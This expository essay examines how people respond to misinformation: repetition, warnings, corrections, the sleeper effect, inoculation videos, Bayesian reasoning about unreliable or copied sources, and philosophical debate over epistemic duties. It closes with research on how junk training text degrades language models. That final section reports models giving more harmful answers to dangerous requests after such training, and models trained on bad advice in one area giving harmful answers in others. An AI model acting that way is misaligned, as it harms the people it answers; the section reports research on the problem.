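Researchers have tested whether awareness helps by warning participants in repetition experiments that some statements are false. In Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis, the effect of repetition on truth ratings was g = 0.34 in studies that gave this warning before the first reading and 0.44 in studies that did not. The effect was 0.38 in studies that gave the warning just before the ratings and 0.37 in studies that did not. Neither difference was statistically reliable.

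Warning people before they read could still have a small benefit. The comparison is between different studies, which also varied in other ways, and for 162 of the 366 estimates the researchers could not tell whether participants had been warned beforehand. Ye and colleagues also cite experiments by Jalbert and colleagues in which a warning before reading reduced the effect.

A general warning doesn't identify the false claims. Suppose Maya, who judged twenty headlines earlier, hears that some of the next twenty are false. She can trust all of them a little less, but if she lowers her ratings of familiar and new claims by the same amount, the effect of repetition stays the same.

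Asking people to judge each statement on first reading works better, leaving an average effect of only 0.10, although the benefit mostly fades within about two days. Judging a claim may lead readers to recall what they know about it, so that they later rely less on how familiar it feels. Alternatively, they may store their verdict in memory along with the claim. Ye and colleagues report that the benefit fades even after accounting for how well people remember the statements, so ordinary forgetting does not fully explain the decline.

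### Cues that a particular claim is false

Readers do best when they are told, during the first reading, that a particular claim is false. In studies that gave such a cue, the average effect of repetition was −0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.33 to −0.03), meaning that people rated repeated claims as slightly less true than new ones. The effect was 0.43 without a cue and 0.70 with a cue that the claim was true.

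There is strong evidence that cues of falsity reduce the effect, but whether they usually reverse it, so that people believe a repeated claim less than a new one, depends on the study. The −0.18 is a plain average that doesn't account for other differences between studies, such as the delay before the test. When Ye and colleagues adjusted for those differences, the cues lowered the effect by 0.66 compared with no cue.

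Ye and colleagues also compared different types of cue in an exploratory analysis:

| Cue that a claim is false | Number of estimates | Reported figure | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful wording, such as "it is unlikely that…" | 7 | −0.57 | −0.87 to −0.29 |
| Sign that the source is unreliable | 16 | −0.73 | −0.95 to −0.50 |
| Correction straight after the claim | 2 | −0.91 | −1.44 to −0.39 |
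| Correction at a later point | 7 | −1.12 | −1.51 to −0.73 |
| Label on the claim | 5 | 0.04 | −0.29 to 0.38 |

The paper reports these figures as effect sizes, but they are probably differences from the effect without a cue. Their average, weighted by the number of estimates, is about −0.68, which is close to the adjusted difference of −0.66 and far from the overall effect size of −0.18.

The distinction between an effect size and a difference matters most for labels. An effect size of 0.04 would mean that labels had almost removed the effect of repetition, while a difference of 0.04 would mean that they had barely changed it. Ye and colleagues describe labels as having no reliable effect, which fits the second reading. But the wording of a label may matter. In one study they cite, a note saying that fact-checkers disputed a claim had little impact, while the label "false" eliminated the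 effect of repetition.

The figure for unreliable sources is the most direct evidence on whether knowing about a source helps. If it is a difference, a cue that the source is unreliable changes the effect from 0.43 to roughly 0.43 − 0.73 = −0.30. Participants who knew that the source was unreliable therefore used this knowledge.

Participants also had an easier task than most newspaper readers. In one kind of experiment, they learned that every statement in a female voice was false, so they could identify those false statements by the voice. But a reader who knows that a third of the evening paper's stories are false doesn't know which ones. Ye and colleagues add that a sign of unreliability may help only if people recall it when they judge the claim.

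### When the reader forgets the source

A discredited message can become more persuasive with time, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. Suppose a resident of the invented town reads the evening paper's false story about forty people in hospital. She knows the paper is unreliable and dismisses the story. A month later a neighbour asks her whether the water is safe. She remembers the story but not where she read it, and advises the neighbour to boil the water.

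The message doesn't have to grow stronger for this to happen. It only has to fade more slowly than the reason for doubting it. These invented numbers show how much the story changes the resident's belief that the water is dangerous, in points on a 100-point scale:

| | Pull of the story | Discount for the bad source | Net change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | +30 | −25 | +5 |
| A month later | +20 | −5 | +15 |

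The story has lost a third of its persuasive force, but its effect on her belief has tripled because she has forgotten most of the discount she applied for its unreliable source.

Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) pooled experiments on the sleeper effect and found that persuasion grew over time when both the arguments and the reason for doubting them had made a strong impression at first. It grew more when people learned that the source was unreliable after reading the message, and among people who were better able, or more motivated, to think about the message. Ability may therefore make this problem worse, perhaps because able readers take in the arguments more thoroughly.

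*The continued influence effect and situation models* offers a reason why the order matters. As people read about an event, they build a mental picture of it, called a situation model. A reader who already knows that the source is unreliable can build her doubt into the picture, but one who finds out later has a finished picture and a separate memory that the source was unreliable. At first the two memories are connected, so she may answer questions about the event sceptically. As the connection weakens, her answers come from the picture alone. The researchers considered 45 minutes of other tasks long enough for the connection to weaken.

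Warning labels on social media have the same weakness. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* reports that fake news warnings help briefly but that partisan bias returns with time. A user who saw an article with a warning on one platform may also receive it from a friend without one, and the warning then helps only if the user remembers it.

Forgetting the source could in principle also explain the effect of repetition. A statement might still seem familiar after the reader has forgotten that it came from a list in an experiment, and she might then credit it to a more reliable source. *The Trajectory of Truth* points out that, if so, the effect of repetition should grow with time. Ye and colleagues' averages for different delays show no such growth. But most of these studies gave people no reason to distrust the source, so the averages do not count against the sleeper effect.

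### Corrections that only partly work

A false claim can keep influencing people who remember that it was wrong, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Suppose a newspaper reports that cheap parts caused a breakdown at the water plant, then prints a retraction. A reader may remember the retraction and still mention cheap parts when someone asks why the plant is unreliable. The retraction removed the cause without giving her another, and a story with a false cause can be easier to reason with than a story without one.

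*Debunking*, a meta-analysis of 52 sets of results from 6,878 people, estimated the size of the problem. It gives each effect as a range:

| Effect | Size (d) |
|---|---|
| Presenting the misinformation | 2.41 to 3.08 |
| Correcting it | 1.14 to 1.33 |
| Influence that remains after the correction | 0.75 to 1.06 |

Corrections clearly help, but much of a false claim's influence survives. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations would mean that the average person who saw the claim and its correction scored higher than 77% to 86% of people who never saw the claim.

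These effects are several times larger than the average effect of repetition, partly because many of the experiments use invented events, about which participants know only what the researchers tell them. The first report can then determine almost everything they believe about the event. People who read a false claim about a familiar politician already have other information and opinions, so neither the claim nor its correction can change their minds as much.

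*Debunking* found that corrections worked less well when people had already come up with reasons supporting the claim. A resident who has explained to herself why a council short of money would buy cheap parts still has that explanation after the newspaper withdraws the story. Intelligent people may be better at producing such explanations, although the meta-analysis summary gives no result for intelligence.

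A correction works better when it repeats the claim it is correcting. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, people read about fictional news events, and a retracted explanation continued to affect their conclusions, but less when the correction explicitly reminded them of the original claim. The reminder also helped them recall the retraction and the true cause. These results suggest that readers benefit from seeing the old and new versions together. Ye and colleagues also conclude that psychologists now seem to have less reason to worry that repeating a falsehood while correcting it will make it more familiar and therefore more believable.

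Corrections of false accusations against people have less consistent results. According to *Did he or didn't he?*, some earlier experiments found that a withdrawn accusation continued to hurt a person's reputation, and others found that it did not. This may be because a description of a person is often a list of unrelated facts, so readers can drop one without affecting the rest, whereas removing a cause from a story leaves part of the story unexplained. An accusation that explains other things about the person may be harder to remove.

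### Training people to spot manipulation

Warnings and corrections need someone to identify the false claim. Psychological inoculation tries to avoid that need by teaching people to recognise common methods of manipulation before they meet them. The name comes from vaccination. A short video or game warns people that someone may try to mislead them, shows them a weak example and explains what is wrong with it.

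Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, tested five videos of about a minute and a half. Each covered one technique, such as a false dichotomy, which presents two options as if there were no others. The examples were humorous and non-political to avoid putting off either political side. In the first five experiments, 5,416 Americans were randomly assigned to watch either one of these videos or an unrelated one, and then rated ten social media posts. Some posts used the technique, and others were similar but neutral.

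The table shows how much each video improved people's ability to tell the two kinds of post apart, in standard deviations. Figures with an asterisk could be due to chance.

| Technique in the video | Recognising the technique | Judging which posts to trust | Choosing which posts to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10* |
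| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10* | 0.11* |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The videos taught people to recognise the techniques quite well, but had less than half as much effect on which posts they trusted, and a slightly smaller effect still on which posts they would share. A viewer can notice that a post uses emotional language and still believe it, or want to share it because it is funny.

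The benefit did not depend consistently on education, numeracy, political views or analytical thinking, so intelligent viewers had no clear advantage in learning from the videos. An experiment with 1,068 people a year later replicated the result for emotional language, with slightly larger effects.

Training can also make people suspicious of everything, as lesson A did to Maya. The laboratory results are hard to explain this way, because becoming equally suspicious of manipulative and neutral posts would not help viewers tell them apart.

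Roozenbeek and colleagues ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements, which about 967,000 people watched. Within a day, some viewers were shown a single headline and asked which technique, if any, it used. They answered correctly slightly more often than similar users who had not seen the video. The difference (h = 0.09) is at most about 4.5 percentage points, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest worthwhile effect size.

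Every headline in that test was manipulative. Someone who had just watched a video about false dichotomies might have chosen that answer for any headline, even a fair one, and still scored well. The test had 11,432 responses from people who had seen a video. If 30% of viewers were shown a question, as planned, only about 4% of those shown a question answered it, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject. The comparison group matched the video group on demographic traits but could have differed in other ways.

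Even in the laboratory, the videos did not teach people to tell truth from falsehood. The manipulative posts were not always false, and real news can be upsetting for good reason. A viewer who has learned to distrust emotional language might doubt an accurate but angry report about a flood and believe a false one that sounds calm. The training would also do little against coverage filtering. The morning paper in the invented town reports each breakdown of the new plant accurately and in neutral language, so its readers would find no trick to recognise.

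Media-literacy training usually gives more general advice, such as to consider whether a source is trustworthy. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite research in which a short list of such tips improved people's detection of false headlines by 0.20 standard deviations. They describe their own effects as generally larger, which is true for recognising techniques. But detecting false headlines is more like deciding which posts to trust, and the videos' effects on that ranged from 0.10 to 0.32, about the same as the tips. Readers who got better at detecting false headlines may also have come to doubt true ones.

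Like knowledge of a bad source, training works only while people remember it. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* tested inoculation training against a misleading petition that suggests scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the climate. In the first study, participants saw the petition immediately after the training, about 10 days later or about 30 days later. Earlier work had found no significant loss of protection after a week, but some researchers expected protection to start fading within two. The paper found that boosters aimed at memory make protection last longer. A training video that someone watches once, between two other clips, may not protect them for long.

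### Checking with other sources

Looking up a doubtful story does not always help readers. Aslett and colleagues (2024) found that people who searched online to check false articles became more likely to believe them. This effect was concentrated among people whose search engines returned low-quality results.

A false story can produce such results because its wording may appear almost nowhere else. Suppose the resident of the invented town searches for "forty in hospital new water plant" on the evening the story appears. The hospital has not yet denied the story, and the morning paper has not yet looked into it. The only pages that use those words are on five sites that copied the evening paper, so she thinks she has six sources when she still has one.

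She could instead leave the story and look up the evening paper. Other sites may have written about its earlier false reports, even if nobody has checked tonight's story. If she looks it up before reading on, she learns about its record while that can still affect how she understands the story. But a new site has no record to find, and a poor source is sometimes right, so she would still have to ring the hospital to find out whether anyone is ill.

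## How much should a careful reasoner learn from a source it distrusts?

A careful reasoner can learn something from most bad sources if she knows how often they report falsehoods and what they tend to leave out. A single unreliable report should usually change her beliefs only slightly. She will find it harder to notice that several reports share one origin, or that someone has selected the evidence. In experiments, most people fail to correct fully for these problems, though more able people do somewhat better. Philosophers disagree about whether ordinary readers should therefore avoid bad sources or read a wider range of them.

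### What one report is worth

Bayes' rule is the mathematical rule for revising a belief when evidence arrives. It is simplest in odds, where a 75% chance becomes odds of 3 to 1:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the evening paper in the invented town prints 90% of the true rumours its reporters hear and 60% of the false ones. A printed rumour then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5. A resident who thinks the rumour that the water is unsafe has a 50% chance of being true starts with odds of 1 to 1. When the paper prints the rumour, her odds become 1.5 to 1, a probability of 1.5 / 2.5 = 60%.

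The same report barely raises the probability of a far-fetched claim. If she had given the rumour a 1% chance, her odds would go from 1:99 to 1.5:99, or a probability of about 1.5%.

She would learn more if she knew that the paper had heard the rumour and not printed it, because when a paper prints nearly everything, leaving a rumour out is stronger evidence than printing it. The paper leaves out 10% of true rumours and 40% of false ones, so the likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, and if she had thought the rumour 50% likely to be true, she should now think it 20% likely.

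Distrust alone does not justify believing the opposite of what a source reports. A resident who distrusts the evening paper should still treat its warning about the water as weak evidence of danger. The warning would be evidence that the water is safe only if the paper were more likely to print a rumour when it is false than when it is true, which would make the likelihood ratio less than 1.

### Five copies of one report

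Suppose five papers, each as unreliable as the evening paper, investigate the rumour independently and all print it. The likelihood ratios multiply to 1.5⁵ = 7.6, and an even chance rises to 88%. But if four of them copied the first without checking, they would have printed the story whether or not it was true. Each copy then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the resident should stay at 60%.

A copy adds evidence only if the copier is less likely to print a false story than a true one. If an editor calls the hospital first, and so drops half of the false stories but only a tenth of the true ones, her decision to print multiplies the odds that the story is true by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. Together with the original report's ratio of 1.5, this turns even odds into 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%.

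Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people make this correction. Participants at the University of Bonn estimated how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers each produced an independent estimate. One group saw all four. The other saw the first computer's estimate and three averages, each of the first estimate and one of the others, much as several newspapers might add their own reporting to one agency story.

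| | Numbers shown in one task | Plain average | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent estimates | 12, 9, 10, 0 | 7.75 | 8 |
| Estimates sharing a source | 12, 10.5, 11, 6 | 9.88 | 9.1 |

Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows that 10.5 is the average of 12 and another number can work out that the other number is 9. The best estimate was therefore 7.75 for everyone. People who averaged the second row counted the 12 too many times. The two groups' answers differed in the expected direction in nine of the ten tasks.

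Enke and Zimmermann scored answers from 0 (full correction for the shared source) to 1 (no correction). Using a statistical model in their appendix, they divided participants into two types and estimated that about 17% corrected almost fully, while the other 83% had an average score of 0.79. Answers in the larger group varied a lot.

Participants with higher cognitive ability, measured by combining school grades with a test of abstract pattern puzzles, did better. Those one standard deviation above average scored about 0.39, compared with 0.66 for the average participant. More effort did not seem to help, since tripling the payment made people work longer but left the error unchanged.

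Most participants could do the arithmetic but did not realise they needed to. The error disappeared when there were only two computers, although in that version the second number shown was already the right answer. The error was also much smaller when people switched between tasks with shared and independent estimates, which drew their attention to the difference. Newspaper readers have a harder task because, unlike the participants, they have no diagram showing which reports share a source.

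### Evidence chosen by an advocate

Some sources report only true facts but select them to win a case, as a lawyer does. Suppose a town's morning paper does this against a new water plant. The plant has a purity test in March, and the paper would print a failed result with 90% probability but would never print a pass. Silence is therefore certain if the plant passed and has a 10% probability if it failed. If the paper prints nothing about the test, the likelihood ratio in favour of a pass is 1 / 0.10 = 10. A resident who began by thinking a pass and a failure equally likely should now be 91% confident that the water passed.

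A hostile paper's silence can therefore be strong evidence, but only for a reader who knows what the paper would have printed. Croce and Piazza (2021) suggested that people can use mainstream news similarly, treating its silence about a story on social media as a sign that the story is false. Boyd Millar (2021), in *Misinformation and the Limits of Individual Responsibility*, replies that such silence often has other explanations. Editors may have thought the story unimportant, or may have covered it when the reader wasn't looking. If the morning paper had only a 30% chance of printing a failed test, its silence would have a ratio of 1 / 0.70 = 1.4, which would raise the chance that there was no failure from 50% to just 59%.

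*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) studied whether people consider what a source has left out. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding others only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it.

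In one task, people who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so each was 70 on average, and the best estimate was

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110.

Someone who forgot the hidden numbers would average the other four and answer 130. The mean answer was 119. It was 110 in a comparison group that saw the same four numbers and two 70s in place of the hidden ones.

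Of the 224 participants across three versions of the experiment, 150 (67%) were not close to the correct method, and 51 of those ignored the hidden numbers entirely. About a fifth of the comparison group also missed the exact method, so some errors had nothing to do with selection. People with better school grades made smaller errors. Practice did not help, even when participants learned the right answer after each round.

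Participants mostly did not think of the hidden numbers. When Enke asked directly for the average of numbers known to be above or below 100, almost 80% of participants gave the right answer. A one-sentence hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut the average error by nearly half. In another version, the computer chose at random which numbers to show, so there was no bias to correct, and many people still ignored the numbers they did not see.

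Intelligence therefore offers some protection here, apparently more than it does against repetition. But participants in both experiments received a complete account of how their information reached them. A clever reader who doesn't know what her newspaper omits lacks the information she needs to correct for it.

### Judging a source by whether it agrees

Readers rarely know a source's likelihood ratio, and they often estimate it by checking whether the source agrees with what they already believe. This is partly reasonable, since a paper that reports the Pacific is a small lake deserves less trust. But readers whose own beliefs are wrong will learn to distrust accurate sources this way.

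Suppose the plant is safe, but a resident is 90% sure that it is unsafe. Two new newspapers open. She thinks each has an even chance of being good (right 90% of the time) or worthless (right half the time). Paper A reports that the plant is safe, and paper B reports that it is unsafe.

Given what she believes, a good paper had only an 18% chance of reporting that the plant was safe (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), while a worthless one had a 50% chance. Her confidence that A is good should fall to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.50) = 26%. By the same reasoning, her confidence in B rises to 62%. She has followed Bayes' rule correctly, but she now trusts the wrong paper and will also discount A's later report on the school roof.

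Many readers would then make the further mistake of using their new levels of trust to weigh the same two reports. She trusted the papers equally at first, so their contradictory reports should cancel out and leave her at 90%. If she uses her new levels of trust instead, she ends up at about 95%. Balanced evidence has made her more certain because she has counted her opinion twice, first to grade the papers and again when combining their reports with it.

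She can avoid this by judging the papers on claims she can check without relying on her opinion of the plant, such as whether their figures match the council's published accounts. The check is imperfect, because a paper can be accurate about budgets and slanted about water.

### Can more evidence make a decision worse?

For an ideal reasoner, free evidence never lowers the expected quality of a decision. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). Any option she would have chosen without the evidence is still open to her afterwards, and she switches only when the evidence makes another option look better. Averaged over all the reports she might receive,

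best expected result after a report ≥ best expected result without one.

Suppose a resident has heard a rumour that her water is unsafe, and thinks there is a 50% chance that it's true. She knows that the evening paper has heard the rumour. Boiling the water is one unit of trouble. Drinking unsafe water unboiled causes either a serious illness, which counts as four units, or a mild one, which counts as 1.5. The table shows her average trouble. The last column shows the case where she finds the paper's story on five sites and treats it as five independent reports.

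| | Does not read the paper | Reads it and counts it once | Reads it and counts it five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious illness | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mild illness | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

If the illness is serious, she boils the water unless she reads the paper and finds no story. The risk is then only 20%, which is low enough for her to stop boiling, so even this poor newspaper helps her a little. If the illness is mild, a single report does not justify boiling, so the paper is useless but harmless. But if she counts that report five times, her estimate of the risk rises to 88% and she boils the water when she shouldn't, which leaves her worse off than if she hadn't read the paper.

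Several of Good's assumptions don't hold for human readers. Reading takes time, and the gain of 0.05 disappears if that time is worth more. The theorem also measures success by the reader's own probabilities. A resident who wrongly believes that the evening paper prints only 10% of false rumours will expect to benefit from reading it, but will make the same bad decision about mild illness as the resident who counts it five times.

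An ideal reasoner can also give worthless information no weight. In an experiment by Gilbert and colleagues (1993), people read about a crime and learned that some of the statements came from unrelated reports. Participants who were doing another task at the same time still judged the criminal more harshly when the unrelated statements made the crime seem worse. Millar adds in *Epistemic Obligations of the Laity* that Pantazi and colleagues (2018) found a similar result without distracting participants.

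### Should lay people avoid dissent from experts?

Millar draws on findings like these to argue that lay people have an obligation to avoid unnecessary exposure to material that rejects a scientific consensus. He considers only questions on which the great majority of relevant researchers agree, such as whether vaccines are safe or whether human activity is warming the climate. He argues that material rejecting the consensus is more likely to contain falsehoods, and that lay readers lack the background knowledge to spot them. Lay readers also cannot fully prevent these falsehoods from influencing their beliefs or fully undo the influence later, and they could learn most of the truths in such material elsewhere. Millar thinks experts may read it, and sometimes should, because they can recognise the errors.

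Millar's rule would have a climate sceptic read climate scientists' reports and avoid the reports he currently agrees with, so the rule does not protect existing errors. The philosopher Neil Levy had argued in 2006 that, on controversial questions, people ought to avoid material that contradicts what they already believe. A sceptic who followed Levy's advice would avoid the scientists' reports.

Psychological evidence supports part of this argument. Millar cites an experiment in which people were warned that a source was unreliable, read its statements three times over two weeks, and still judged them probably or certainly true almost 70% of the time. But his claim that lay readers can do little to protect themselves is too strong. Repetition has less effect when there are clear signs that the source is unreliable, or when people judge a statement's accuracy the first time they read it. Millar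 could answer that this protection may not last, and that people who read for interest seldom stop to judge each claim.

The rule also depends on readers recognising the consensus. Someone who thinks scientists are corrupt will not accept that their agreement settles anything. Millar replies that there is far more evidence of bias and dishonesty among political and religious leaders. Millar adds that readers don't need to assess the arguments or identify every false expert, only to find out what most scientists think, for instance from a national academy's report. This is good advice for readers who are unsure whom to trust, but it is unlikely to persuade those who have already decided.

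Consensus can also be mistaken. Lay people who followed the rule would learn of a mistake late, after experts had examined the dissenting evidence and changed their view. For most people, this delay is a minor drawback on questions they could not have settled themselves.

### Should readers diversify instead?

Alex Worsnip (2019) argues that people have an obligation to diversify their sources, which sounds like the opposite rule. He is writing about partisan news, where there is often no expert consensus to guide the reader. The case for diversity is strong when sources filter their coverage. The two rules are compatible, since a person could read newspapers from both political sides and still avoid articles claiming that vaccines cause autism.

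But Millar doubts that a varied diet can undo the effects of false claims. Croce and Piazza proposed that social media users also follow traditional news that meets journalistic standards. Millar objects that a reader may never come across the correction, and that corrections usually help only partly and for a short time. Traditional news can even repeat the falsehood, since reporters often cover a politician's false statement and give both sides equal space.

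A defender of diversity can accept all of this and still recommend varied sources, because partial improvement is worth having. If the benefit fades when people return to their old sources, as it did for Broockman and Kalla's Fox viewers, that is a reason to keep a varied diet. But variety works only if the sources fail in different ways. A second newspaper that copies the first adds nothing, and one that invents stories does not make up for those the first leaves out.

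### Is the reader or the environment at fault?

Both rules assume that readers could do better. In *Bad Beliefs*, Levy (2022) now argues that people who reject established science usually reason much as everyone else does. He compares them to a traveller who reads the tourist office's map correctly but gets lost because pranksters have altered it.

People rely on others for most of what they know, and they respond to what Levy calls higher-order evidence, or evidence about how much to trust other evidence. If everyone a person trusts dismisses climate science, she has a reason to doubt it, even if the temperature records support it. Levy would therefore put more effort into cleaning up the information environment than into correcting individuals, for example by making it harder for people without expertise to look like experts.

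Levy himself says that the traveller in the comparison is blameless only while he has no reason to suspect the map. A reader who already knows that a source is bad has such a reason. Levy's best reply is that her sense of which sources are bad comes from the same polluted surroundings, so she may distrust the accurate ones. Millar accepts that people may expect better intentions from those who share their values, but argues that shared values are no reason to think a political or religious leader understands the climate.

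In *Bad Beliefs*, a reply to Levy with the same main title, Gadsby objects that much belief change is not a response to evidence. He describes an experiment in which people were assigned to defend or prosecute a man who, the researchers said, had been charged with embezzlement. Those assigned to defend him came to think him more innocent, though they had neither heard nor prepared any arguments. Their "defense" was a game in which they pressed the space bar when a certain word appeared. Gadsby calls such changes arational, because a process that ignores evidence is neither a good nor a bad response to it.

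He also counts the illusory truth effect as a change in belief that doesn't depend on trusting the source. Levy can reasonably reply that people do take trust into account in such cases when there are clear signs of whether the source is trustworthy, though the Harris experiment is still a problem for Levy's view.

Gadsby also thinks individuals can improve their own surroundings, because it is often easy to see whether a community cares about truth, even if it is hard to tell an expert from a fraud. The message board 4chan, for example, where several conspiracy theories began or spread, carried a notice that only a fool would take its posts as fact. Levy could answer that few bad sources carry such a notice, and that a slanted newspaper or a fake journal looks much like a good one. Gadsby's advice is therefore most useful for places whose faults are obvious. Even then, people may not follow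 it, since Gadsby himself points out that they choose their friends for jokes and loyalty, not accuracy, and see nothing wrong with that.

### Missing voices and distrusted voices

How to help someone with a poor information diet depends on why better sources don't influence her. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, C. Thi Nguyen (2020) distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers. People in an epistemic bubble don't hear other voices, perhaps only because their friends share similar articles. People in an echo chamber may hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them.

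Suppose the hospital announces that the town's water has made nobody ill. A resident in a bubble has never heard this and may change her mind when a neighbour tells her. A resident in an echo chamber belongs to a group whose leader has warned that the hospital will deny everything, whether or not people are ill. For her, the denial has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change her belief about the water. It may increase her trust in the leader, who predicted it.

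More exposure can therefore help the first resident and fail with the second, who needs a reason to trust the hospital again. She might get one from a friend whose mother works on the ward, or from a claim she can check herself.

Many people both distrust a source and haven't seen its reports. The Fox viewers accepted some of what CNN told them, even though their avoidance of it could look like settled distrust. One way to tell distrust from lack of exposure is therefore to show someone a report she missed and see whether her belief changes.

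## What does poor training text do to language models?

Poor training text can lower a language model's scores on reasoning tests and make its answers more harmful, but the damage varies greatly between models. In one set of experiments, training on short, popular social media posts lowered reasoning scores by 4 to 15 points compared with training on longer posts that nobody had reacted to. Training a model on bad advice about one subject can also make it give harmful answers about others. But including some abusive text in the training data can make a model easier to correct later.

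### Learning by prediction

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model gives every possible next token a probability. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. It measures each error as

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next).

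Suppose a model in training reaches the words "water from the new plant is" in the invented town's evening paper. It gives "safe" a probability of 60% and "dangerous" 10%. The next word is "dangerous", so the loss is −ln(0.10) = 2.3, compared with 0.5 if the word had been "safe". Training then adjusts the model to make "dangerous" more likely after these words and, to some extent, after similar ones.

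Training on a sentence doesn't involve checking whether it is true. A person can stop reading a newspaper or disbelieve what it says, but training treats its sentences like any others. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) adds that models don't get bored, so they may take in more repetitive or obviously invented text than people would.

A model can learn to predict a falsehood without repeating it to everyone who asks. To predict well, it also has to learn that the evening paper and the hospital write different things about the water. After pretraining, developers train the model further on examples of good answers. This stage, called post-training, affects the kind of text the model produces by default.

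### Four models on a diet of junk posts

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether further pretraining on junk text does lasting damage to a model's abilities. They used four finished chat models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The training text came from a million public Twitter/X posts, which the version of the paper submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference dates to 2010.

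The researchers defined junk in two ways:

- By engagement. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and, in the revised version of October 2026, no such reactions.
- By content. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled posts as junk if they contained things like conspiracy theories, clickbait or boasts about a perfect life. The comparison posts were accurate, thoughtful or educational. The labels matched human judgements 76% of the time.

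The junk and comparison sets each contained about 1.22 million tokens. Each model trained on its set three times. It then trained on 5,000 examples of instructions and good answers, because training on raw posts weakens a chat model's ability to follow instructions.

The table shows how the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model performed as its training text included a larger share of junk under the engagement definition. ARC-Challenge tests reasoning with school science questions, which the model answers after a prompt to think step by step. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine details in a long text. AdvBench consists of harmful requests, and another model rates how dangerous the replies are.

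| Training posts | Reasoning | Long texts | Danger rating (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| 0% junk | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% junk | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Making a fifth of the training text junk had almost no effect, but raising the share from four fifths to all of it lowered the reasoning score by seven points. Under the content definition, Llama's reasoning score stayed at about 77 as long as at least a fifth of the posts were good, but fell to 67.7 when all of them were junk. Both patterns suggest that mixing junk with better text limits the harm.

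The paper's headline figures come from Llama, whose reasoning score fell the most. The other models also did worse on junk than on comparison posts, but often by much less:

| Model and parameters | Reasoning | Long texts | Danger rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 72.1 → 57.2 | 89.7 → 71.0 | 68.0 → 88.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 88.0 → 83.5 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 43.2 → 44.4 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 90.3 → 86.4 | 94.1 → 93.3 | 39.0 → 46.4 |
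| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 38.1 → 31.4 | 67.8 → 47.6 | 71.2 → 88.0 |

The researchers report effect sizes (g) above 0.3 for the declines. Here g is the average decline divided by the spread between four very different models, so it is a poor measure of how much any one of them declined.

### How much of the damage comes from the junk?

Any further training can disturb a finished model, so the revised paper adds two more comparisons for Llama. One uses C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages, and the other randomly chosen posts from the same Twitter/X collection.

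| Further training text | Reasoning | Long texts | Danger rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long posts without reactions | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Clean web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Junk lowered the reasoning score by 20 points, but clean web pages also lowered it by almost 11, so about half of the loss may have come from the extra training itself. Junk is more likely to have caused the loss on long texts, where it lowered the score by 23 points and clean pages lowered it by less than 4. Random posts lowered the reasoning score no more than clean pages did, but they lowered the long-text score much more.

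Short training texts are an obvious explanation, since a model trained on thousands of one-line posts may answer briefly. To test this, Xing and colleagues selected posts by length alone and by popularity alone. Training on short posts lowered the reasoning score by 10.0 points compared with long ones, and training on popular posts lowered it by 16.6 points compared with posts that got no reaction. In the test on long texts, post length made slightly more difference than popularity (16.9 points against 13.7).

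Errors on the science questions also suggest that length is only part of the cause. After training on short posts, the model gave no reasoning in 30% of its wrong answers. After training on posts that were both short and popular, it gave none in 75% of them, and it got more questions wrong overall. The model had become less likely to work through problems, which is different from forgetting science.

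It is unclear why popular posts make worse training text. The junk posts were angrier and more negative than the comparison posts, and used "I" and "me" more often, but the researchers did not vary these features separately. Repetition is an unlikely cause, because 14% of the comparison posts were exact duplicates and only 5% of the junk posts were.

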